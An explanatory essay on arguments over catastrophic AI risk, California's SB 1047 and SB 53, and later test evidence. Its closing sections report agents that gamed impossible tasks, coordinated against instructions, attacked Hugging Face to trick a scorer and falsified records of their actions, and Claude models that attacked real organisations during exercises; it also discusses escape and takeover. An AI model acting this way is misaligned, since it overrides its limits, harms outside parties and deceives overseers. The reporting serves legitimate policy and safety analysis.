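One of Alexander's own stories shows how this can happen to an organisation. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander tells the story to show that Amodei was sincere, and it does, but it also shows the pressure that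 sincere people face inside a company that needs money.

Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Frightening people is riskier than other ways of selling software because it invites lawsuits, boycotts and strict laws. In September the warnings also brought public contempt from the president. These risks make a deliberate plot less likely, but companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and Karpf's criticism does not require a plot.

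### Why a motive does not settle the question

If a leaked memo proved that Anthropic's warnings had been a sales strategy from the beginning, it would ruin the company's reputation, but it would not make AI any safer. A warning that a company made for profit, without checking the facts, could still be true.

A probability example shows what the memo would change. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some AI disaster at 5%, and an independent researcher is four times as likely to warn of it if the danger is real as if it is not. If the researcher warns of it, the listener's estimate should rise to about 17%. If the warning instead comes from a company that would give it in either case because alarm is good for sales, it carries no information about the danger, and the estimate should stay at 5%. The estimate should fall below 5% only if the company were more likely to warn about an imaginary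 danger than a real one, and nobody has suggested why that would be so.

Showing that a speaker has a motive for a warning removes one reason to believe it, but not the others. A reader who distrusts Amodei completely still has to consider the break-in at Hugging Face and the opinions of researchers with no financial stake in Anthropic.

The same reasoning applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to the companies that would slow down. Amodei also wants to keep the American export controls on China, which restrict where chipmakers can sell. Huang would have good reason to call the predictions unscientific whether or not they were, so his doing so is little evidence that they are. He also said that AI companies should pause or slow their work if they feel it is out of control. That remark deserves more attention because such a slowdown could reduce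 Nvidia's sales.

Investors also have financial interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen's firm profits when the start-ups it backs grow quickly and cheaply. LeCun, the only one of the three Turing Award winners who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Pointing to self-interest is therefore as good a reply to Sacks as it is to Amodei, though it doesn't show that Sacks, Andreessen and LeCun are wrong about the risk, or that strict rules wouldn't hurt small companies.

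The argument would continue even if everyone with money at stake were ignored. Kokotajlo risked $2 million to be free to criticise OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no known stake in a loosely regulated industry, think warnings of catastrophe are a poor basis for law.

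## How the arguments were used over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators. Over the summer, investors, technology companies and members of Congress campaigned against the bill, and legislators softened it several times. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

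Most of the main opponents of SB 1047 gave their reasons in letters or newspaper articles, so readers can check how much of their case depended on doubt about catastrophic AI risk.

### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Computing gets cheaper, so a start-up that reached 10^26 operations a few years later for $20 million would have been exempt under the cost condition. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning trained it further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing figures, but the dollar figures could rise only with inflation.

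The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime
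- other harms of comparable severity

The bill would not have held developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as a recipe for poison in a library book.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety plan that explained how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, and publish the plan with any trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests, keep the results and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

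Reasonable care is an old standard from negligence law. It means acting as a sensible person would in the same position, and it doesn't require certainty. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its safety plan was worse than those of companies with comparable models. Casper and colleagues later looked for a rule of this kind in seven jurisdictions and found none.

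If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine would be at most $10 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster. But the Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders.

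Most of these duties require a company to plan, test and report, so they are what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk goes further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can yet justify that kind of restriction.

### Models "not yet known to exist"

Opponents could support the charge of speculation by quoting the bill's supporters. The Assembly committee's staff analysis, which strongly favoured SB 1047, described it as a response to "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", a phrase people often misattribute to the bill itself. The legislators' own findings said only that future AI "may" have the potential to help create weapons of mass destruction. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a website that promoted the bill, also acknowledged that current models lacked the abilities in question, but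 said models trained in the next couple of years might have them.

Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, called an early draft "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He thought Wiener had written it to satisfy a small group of people who believe that AI threatens humanity's existence. There is some truth in this account of the bill's origins, though it doesn't settle whether the group was right. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that an acquaintance was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out what to say on the drive to the senator's office. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, one of them an arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Musk's company xAI.

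Laws often apply to things that do not exist yet, as building codes mostly do. But engineers know how buildings collapse, and nobody had comparable knowledge of how an AI model might cause mass casualties. Wiener's bill partly allowed for this ignorance by requiring developers to investigate the risk. If the next models turned out to be harmless, a developer would have written a plan, run its tests, paid an auditor and released its product.

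### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the tests

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the fullest argument from uncertainty. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she objected that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Citing a paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models leading to mass casualties or weapons. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

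Lofgren was right that AI had not caused mass casualties, but the bill's supporters were talking about models that companies would soon build, and the absence of past deaths is weak evidence about those. She also called the bill's concern existential, although half a billion dollars of damage is far short of extinction. The Nation (2024) pointed out in reply that the bill was directly concerned with more practical harms, such as cyberattacks.

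She used a looser standard of evidence for her own prediction that companies might leave California or withhold models there. She wrote that this was "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently decided not to release some models in Europe. This reasoning is fair, since a small event can show how a larger one might happen. But anyone who accepts it should also accept small AI incidents as evidence about large ones.

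Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, then urged Newsom to veto the bill, complaining of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The Los Angeles Times (2024) agreed in an editorial reply that there were good bills against deepfakes and other present misuse, but saw no reason why passing them should stop the state from also trying to prevent future harm.

Lofgren had a better argument about testing. She pointed out that nobody had standard tests to establish whether a model could cause a critical harm, so the bill relied on science that did not exist. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman of Meta made the same complaint in a letter to Wiener, objecting to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Someone who is terrified of AI could agree with both of them, because it is possible to doubt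 the tests without doubting the danger.

Under the bill, each developer would design its own tests and be judged by what a careful developer would do. The final text required developers only to "consider" official guidance, so they could comply before any was ready. This kept the bill flexible, but a company could not know in advance whether a jury would find its tests good enough. Lofgren took the lack of standard tests as a reason to wait, though it could equally be a reason to make the companies start developing them, since they have the models and most of the people who understand those models.

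KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that some industry figures were dismissing worries about catastrophic AI risk as science fiction, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, opposed the bill. Unlike them, he had not changed his position, since he has long said that he isn't worried about catastrophic risk.

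### Start-ups and open models

Most of the other objections were about cost. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter objecting to the bill's vague language, according to The Markup (2024).

Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, predicted that the bill would harm small companies, universities and developers of open models, which have the least money. She objected that the original developer would be liable when someone else misused a model, so developers would "act defensively". She also feared that programmers would stop building on open models if a company could switch those models off. She did not argue that catastrophe was unlikely.

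Andrew Ng argued against regulating models at all in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its maker cannot control which. He concluded that legislators should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. The comparison works well for many uses of AI. A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans should answer for those decisions, whoever built the model. The comparison works less well for a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, because a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into something. How much the general-purpose product contributes to the harm also matters. Almost any motor will turn a bomb's fins, so a particular motor contributes little, but the bill covered only harm that a model caused or "materially enabled".

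Ng also repeated his accusation that some owners of closed models were lobbying for rules to hurt their open competitors, but OpenAI and Google opposed this bill.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because many had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to spending on computing for one model, not to money raised. The firm's complaint about fine-tuning was stronger. When it wrote on 2 August, the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. The firm cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, and argued that a fixed number of operations would soon cover many more companies. Legislators then added the $10 million condition, which largely solved this problem.

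Andreessen Horowitz also argued that lawyers would advise executives to list every conceivable risk in their statements to the state, which would make the serious ones hard to find. This is a real weakness of disclosure rules in general, but it is at least as good a reason to improve the forms as to abolish them.

Open models were the hardest problem because once a developer has released one for download, it cannot recall the copies or stop people from changing them. In a reply to Li, Yoshua Bengio (2024) gave the example of an open model that people were using on a large scale to make child pornography, against its developer's terms. He also acknowledged that more advanced open models would face serious obligations. Lofgren cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models but not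 restrict them yet. Both were right about the evidence they cited, but the agency was judging the models of 2024, while Bengio worried that if a much more capable one proved dangerous, it would be too late to act.

### A job for Washington

In a letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely and did not call the risk speculative (OpenAI, 2024). He treated chemical, biological and nuclear risks as a matter of national security, and argued that the federal government should therefore deal with them, since it had the expertise and a single set of rules would be better than a patchwork. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers out of the state.

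Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was fair, although someone who thinks a state should not regulate something doesn't need to criticise individual provisions. The bill also would not have applied where federal law overrode it, so OpenAI's argument would have been much stronger if Congress had been about to act. Kwon listed several federal bills, but the ones he said OpenAI had endorsed would have supported a federal safety institute, research and education, and would not have imposed SB 1047's duties on OpenAI.

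Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional version of this argument, saying that the bill would burden trade between states far more than it would help Californians. The firm considered the benefits "essentially nil", mainly because making bioweapons and attacking computer networks were already crimes. Those laws punish the attacker but give a developer little reason to check whether its product would help with an attack.

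### Claims that the text did not support

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collected four claims about the bill that it judged false or misleading.

Critics said the bill would require developers to prove or guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", under a definition that did not require full certainty. Ng still wrote of guarantees on 29 August, after legislators had changed the standard to reasonable care.

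The bill at first required developers to sign their safety statements under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying, but the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to prison "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz was more careful, accepting that perjury has to be wilful but objecting that executives would be swearing to guesses about unlikely events. Legislators removed the perjury clause.

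Li's claim about shutdowns is harder to judge. She said the required "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. The Assembly committee had told open-source developers in June that they could "rest easy", because companies needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. But the definition of shutdown in the committee's document included "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings accepts that this could have caused confusion, and the final text added the limit. Li had found a real ambiguity, but she wrote as if the bill could be read only one way.

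Opponents also said repeatedly that the bill applied to small companies and academics. Li worried about "budding coders" who could not predict every use of their model. Very few of them would spend $100 million on computing to train a model, which was the bill's threshold. In an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus answered that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters, not a prediction of every use.

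According to Brookings, the false claim about certainty probably helped get the "reasonable assurance" standard replaced with "reasonable care", which may have demanded less of developers. But judges have applied reasonable care for centuries, so companies would have had a better idea of what the law meant.

Both sides also quoted opinion polls and accused each other of loading the questions. A question that mentions safety tests for dangerous AI is likely to draw more support for a bill than one that mentions fines on start-ups. Few voters had read either the bill or the letters, so the polls are better evidence of how people react to the wording than of what they thought about SB 1047.

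### How much of the opposition rested on uncertainty

The table sorts the opponents who explained themselves publicly.

| Opponent | Main objection | Other objections |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren | Too little evidence of danger, and no reliable tests | Open models, companies leaving |
| Nancy Pelosi | Harm to California's AI industry | The bill is "ill informed" |
| Fei-Fei Li | Cost to small developers, open models and universities | Neglect of present harms; misreading of who is covered |
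| Andrew Ng | Legislators should regulate uses, not models | "Hypothetical harms", open models; misreading of the standard of care |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Cost to start-ups | Constitutional limits, lack of standard tests, open models |
| Meta | No existing standards to meet | Open models, innovation |
| Google | Cost of doing business in California | |
| OpenAI | Federal government should regulate | Innovation, engineers leaving |

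Only Lofgren made doubt about the danger itself a main part of her case. Ng raised it in passing, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz objected more narrowly to the tests. Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, mostly talked about California as the birthplace of AI and sided with Li. KQED reports that she denied her opposition had to do with a possible race between Wiener and her daughter for her seat.

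The companies the bill would have regulated therefore made less use of uncertainty than the politicians did. This weakens the comparison with the tobacco strategy, in which the companies themselves led the denial. OpenAI would have struggled to call the danger imaginary after Altman had warned Congress about it. However, letters to legislators are only the public part of a lobbying campaign, and the companies may have argued differently in private. They could also leave the argument about evidence to a member of Congress, whose doubts would be more persuasive than theirs. OpenAI's letter quoted Lofgren with approval, but only on the economy.

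### What supporters claimed

Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum" and argued that society does not let drug makers or aircraft manufacturers police themselves. He wanted to end a system in which companies "grade their own homework", yet he praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks. The yearly audit would have made cheating harder, but the company would have hired the auditor, who would have checked whether it was following the law and its own plan.

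Wiener's office helped place Bengio's article, a fact disclosed in a note beneath it. Such help is ordinary in politics and does not make Bengio's opinion less sincere. Li's opponents could fairly ask her side to be equally open about money. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk also supported the bill. Musk called it "a tough call" on X. His company, xAI, was building models large enough to fall under such a law. The bill alone doesn't show whether his support was a sacrifice or, since Hendrycks advised xAI, a sign that he expected to cope with the rules better than his rivals.

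Some supporters overstated how close the danger was. An article in CalMatters (2024) listed bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the things AI systems "could potentially" do, and added, "These aren't science fiction scenarios. They're real possibilities that demand immediate attention." It omitted that no existing model could do these things, which the bill's own promoters accepted. The Assembly committee promised "a strong framework" against a loss of control that might end in human extinction, but a duty to take reasonable care, backed by a fine of a tenth of the computing cost, would offer little protection against that. A more accurate case for the bill would have been that the dangerous abilities might arrive within a few years, and that passing a law and building the institutions to enforce it takes about that long.

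### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July. In August, after legislators had made several of them, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain and did not fully endorse the bill.

The most important change concerned enforcement. According to Brookings, the earlier version let the Attorney General sue a company for careless safety practices before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted the state to wait until critical harm had happened or was imminent, a change Brookings thinks greatly weakened the bill. The final text is slightly stronger than Brookings's summary suggests. It puts that condition on the large fines but lists court orders as a remedy without it, so a judge might have allowed the Attorney General to seek an order earlier.

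Uncertainty provides a good argument for Anthropic's approach. If nobody knows which precautions work, officials may enforce the wrong ones, while a company that fears having to pay large damages after an accident has a reason to find the right ones itself. This works for harms that a company can survive and pay for, but it works badly for the largest harms, because the company might be bankrupt by the time a court ruled, and no court would exist after human extinction. For those harms, the state has to act beforehand or rely on the company's conscience. People who suspect Anthropic of self-interest can also point out that the change it asked for protected it from lawsuits. But a company that wanted strict rules to drive out its competitors would be unlikely to ask for weaker rules for everyone.

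### Newsom's veto

In his three-page veto message, Newsom (2024) expressed more support for the bill's aims than many reports suggested. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said California might well need its own law if Congress failed to act. In these passages he rejected both Lofgren's request to wait and OpenAI's preference for federal rules.

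Newsom said that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He thought the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which presumably means a study of what AI can do and how fast that is changing. This standard is much easier to meet than proof of past harm, because researchers can measure the abilities of successive models even if no model has hurt anyone.

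But Newsom was not consistent about the standard. In other passages he praised bills on "specific, known risks" and, in the same words as Lofgren's letter, work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". A danger from models that nobody has built is not demonstrable in that sense, however carefully researchers study the trend. A legislator drafting the next bill could not have told from the message whether a good forecast would meet the standard. Lofgren took the message as support for her view. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that AI rules should rest on "empirical data".

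Governor Newsom's examples of sound evidence were also unfinished. The US AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance, and his own agencies were still studying threats to California's infrastructure.

Newsom objected to the size threshold because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He thought that regulating only the most expensive models might give people a false sense of security. He could well be right, since a small model trained on biological data might help a weapons maker more than a large chatbot would. But he offered no evidence, and his objection is a prediction about models that do not exist yet. Critics disliked the bill for relying on such predictions. The objection is also an odd reason for a veto, which left both small and large models without the bill's rules. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is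 to cover the dangerous small ones too.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a "high-risk" setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This is Ng's argument about the blender. It applies well to harms that depend on the setting, such as bad advice from a hospital's software. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. The duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a company would have written one safety plan rather than one for each basic function.

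Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A statement from Wiener's office rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had written "Safety protocols must be adopted" while vetoing a bill whose main effect would have been to make companies adopt them. Newsom may have sincerely wanted a better bill, or he may have wanted to please a powerful industry in his state without sounding careless. The bill he signed a year later gives some evidence about which of his objections mattered.

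### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on guardrails for AI, including the trajectory analysis that he had found missing, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was one of the bill's best-known opponents, so choosing her looked like a way to get mild recommendations. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, was less mild than supporters of SB 1047 might have feared. In it, Bommasani and colleagues resolved the ambiguity in Newsom's message by arguing that governments need not wait for observed harm and can use forecasting, testing and simulation.

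They cited the history of tobacco to argue that companies should be made to disclose what they know. They also noted that weak federal tobacco rules overrode stronger state ones. This is relevant to OpenAI's letter, because a company that asks for federal rules in place of state rules may get strong federal rules, weak ones or none.

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), but at that stage it only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre for researchers. Wiener did not add duties for AI companies until July, after the experts had reported. The committee's language had also changed. A year earlier its staff had described models not yet known to exist, but in their July 2025 analysis of SB 53 they wrote that frontier models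 "pose serious catastrophic risks".

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model they release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing centre. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

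| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
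| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same computing threshold and adds a test of the company's size. It also applies whether a model is used in a hospital or to write emails. His objections about size and use therefore cannot have been decisive, unless he changed his mind. The important difference is that SB 53 makes developers disclose their plans and accidents, while SB 1047 would also have let the state punish them for releasing a model without reasonable care.

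SB 53 follows the evidence-gathering approach that Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues and even Narayanan and Kapoor support. Lofgren's complaint about missing tests applies less to it, because a developer can describe its tests honestly even if they are poor. The drawback is that the state may get only an honest description. The law still allows a company to release a new model that its tests show is dangerous, unless the company's own safety plan forbids it.

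## Whether the claims can be tested, and what the tests show

In her 2024 letter against SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren said she saw little evidence that advanced AI models could cause mass harm, and that nobody had reliable tests for it. Since then, testers have built much harder tests, and AI models have broken into the computers of real companies. "AI could cause a catastrophe" covers several claims, some far easier to test than others, so how much this settles depends on which claim is meant.

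| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can carry out serious cyberattacks | A model breaks into a well-defended network without human help | Models keep failing against well-defended networks |
| Models help people make biological weapons | Novices with a model do much better at the necessary laboratory work than novices with a search engine | Both groups do about equally well |
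| Models act against instructions | A model does harm outside its task when confusion cannot explain it | The behaviour stops once the instructions and the setting are clear |
| AI escapes human control for good | A system keeps operating for months while its makers and governments try to stop it | Systems that could escape have many chances to do so and never take one |
| AI causes human extinction | Nobody would be left to observe it | People flourish for decades alongside AI far more capable than they are |

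A person can accept the claim about cyberattacks and reject the one about extinction, and many do.

### Breaking into a defended network

The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder simulations, and on 1 December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of them. Zero Energy imitates a company network with stronger security, and its builders left no deliberate way in. They spent five months on it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s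 hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin gives these results:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that his staff had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team probably matters most, because defenders would have 15 hours to notice an intruder who needs that long. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, supports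 this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, barely above its predecessor's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The objection that safeguards were missing is weaker. Safeguards limit what the public can do with a model, but AI companies run their own models without them during testing, and someone who stole a model might remove them.

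In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The claim that models can carry out serious cyberattacks is therefore well supported, but nobody has shown that a model can defeat an alert security team at a power company, which is closer to what a catastrophe would require.

### Biological weapons

Researchers could test the claim about biological weapons safely by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and comparing those who have an AI model with those who have only a search engine. The difference between the two groups would measure what Bommasani, Narayanan and their co-authors called marginal risk.

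The public evidence from AI companies is less direct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of the seven kinds of harm it covers. People are evidently attempting such misuse, but it's unclear from a blocked attempt how far they would have got, or whether a textbook would have helped them as much. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices, but this was the company's judgement of its own product. A legislator who wants to know how much AI adds to the danger should ask for trials with novices before relying on either company's evidence.

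### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It later invited researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

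Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked a real company to get around that check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

This is strong evidence that models can act outside their instructions, because agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was not part of their task and joined in anyway. It is weaker evidence of hostility towards people. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Agents falsified some of the record of their own actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, but the cases the investigators saw were small, easily noticed experiments.

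METR itself describes most of the investigation's limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, looked at about a week of events, and relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing else that mattered to the conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, a kind of pressure Karpf worried about. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, and disclosing this pressure helps readers judge them.

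### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. It added a fourth incident in September. In each case Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

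Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the incidents and changed the evidence the model saw. If confusion about whether the internet was real explained the behaviour, clearer evidence should have ended it.

The results differed between models. Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It behaved much the same when researchers gave it stronger signs that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model, used only for research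 inside Anthropic, had stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most replays.

Opus 4.7 therefore looks like a careless model that clearer instructions would help, while Mythos 5 is more worrying. But none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits, so saying Claude disobeyed is too strong, and Anthropic's word, "recklessness", fits better.

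Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers will correct such problems as they appear, but newer models give this argument mixed support. In a recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later Claude models acted harmfully about 30% of the time. The later models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about the comparison. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

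### Losing control for a few days and for good

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening. According to a lawsuit California filed in November, OpenAI also told the state's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These losses of control were temporary. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though METR does not know why so many ended at once. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems lasted longer.

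Escaping for good would require much more: an aim that outlasted the AI system's task, a supply of computing power, and the ability to survive a determined effort to remove it. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, so they had no obvious reason to continue after the test. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given. Researchers can test some of the necessary abilities separately, but nobody has tested whether a system with all of them could withstand attempts by companies and governments to shut it down.

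No AI has escaped for good, but that is only modest reassurance, for the reason S.K. gave about takeover attempts. The July incident is only modest evidence that an attempt would succeed, and the claim remains untested.

People can assess the claim about extinction only through the claims that lead up to it, which limits how much any cyber test can show. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks extinction would first require AI that can break into most of the world's networks, which she considers 20% likely, and then several further disasters. Even if a new test raised the 20% to 100%, her estimate of extinction would rise only fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05%, for example, unless the test also gave evidence about the later disasters. An advocate who presents the Zero Energy result as proof that humanity is in danger leaves out most of the steps between that result and extinction.

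### The damage compared with SB 1047

None of these incidents came close to SB 1047's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Even Amodei calls the damage at Hugging Face minimal. In Anthropic's most harmful cases, Opus 4.7 copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and Mythos 5 got into a security firm's database. Such incidents still cost money. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, though that is less than a thousandth of the $500 million threshold.

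The conduct comes closer to meeting the bill's terms than the damage does, because the bill covered models that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A human employee who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test could have faced prosecution.

The attack also came mainly from what OpenAI says was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it. SB 1047's duties to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down began before training, so they would have covered the prototype if it was large enough.

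### A warning or a security failure

People who already feared AI tend to see the July attack as confirming their fears. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Others see a failure of ordinary security. A coalition of 15 states blamed inadequate safeguards and oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

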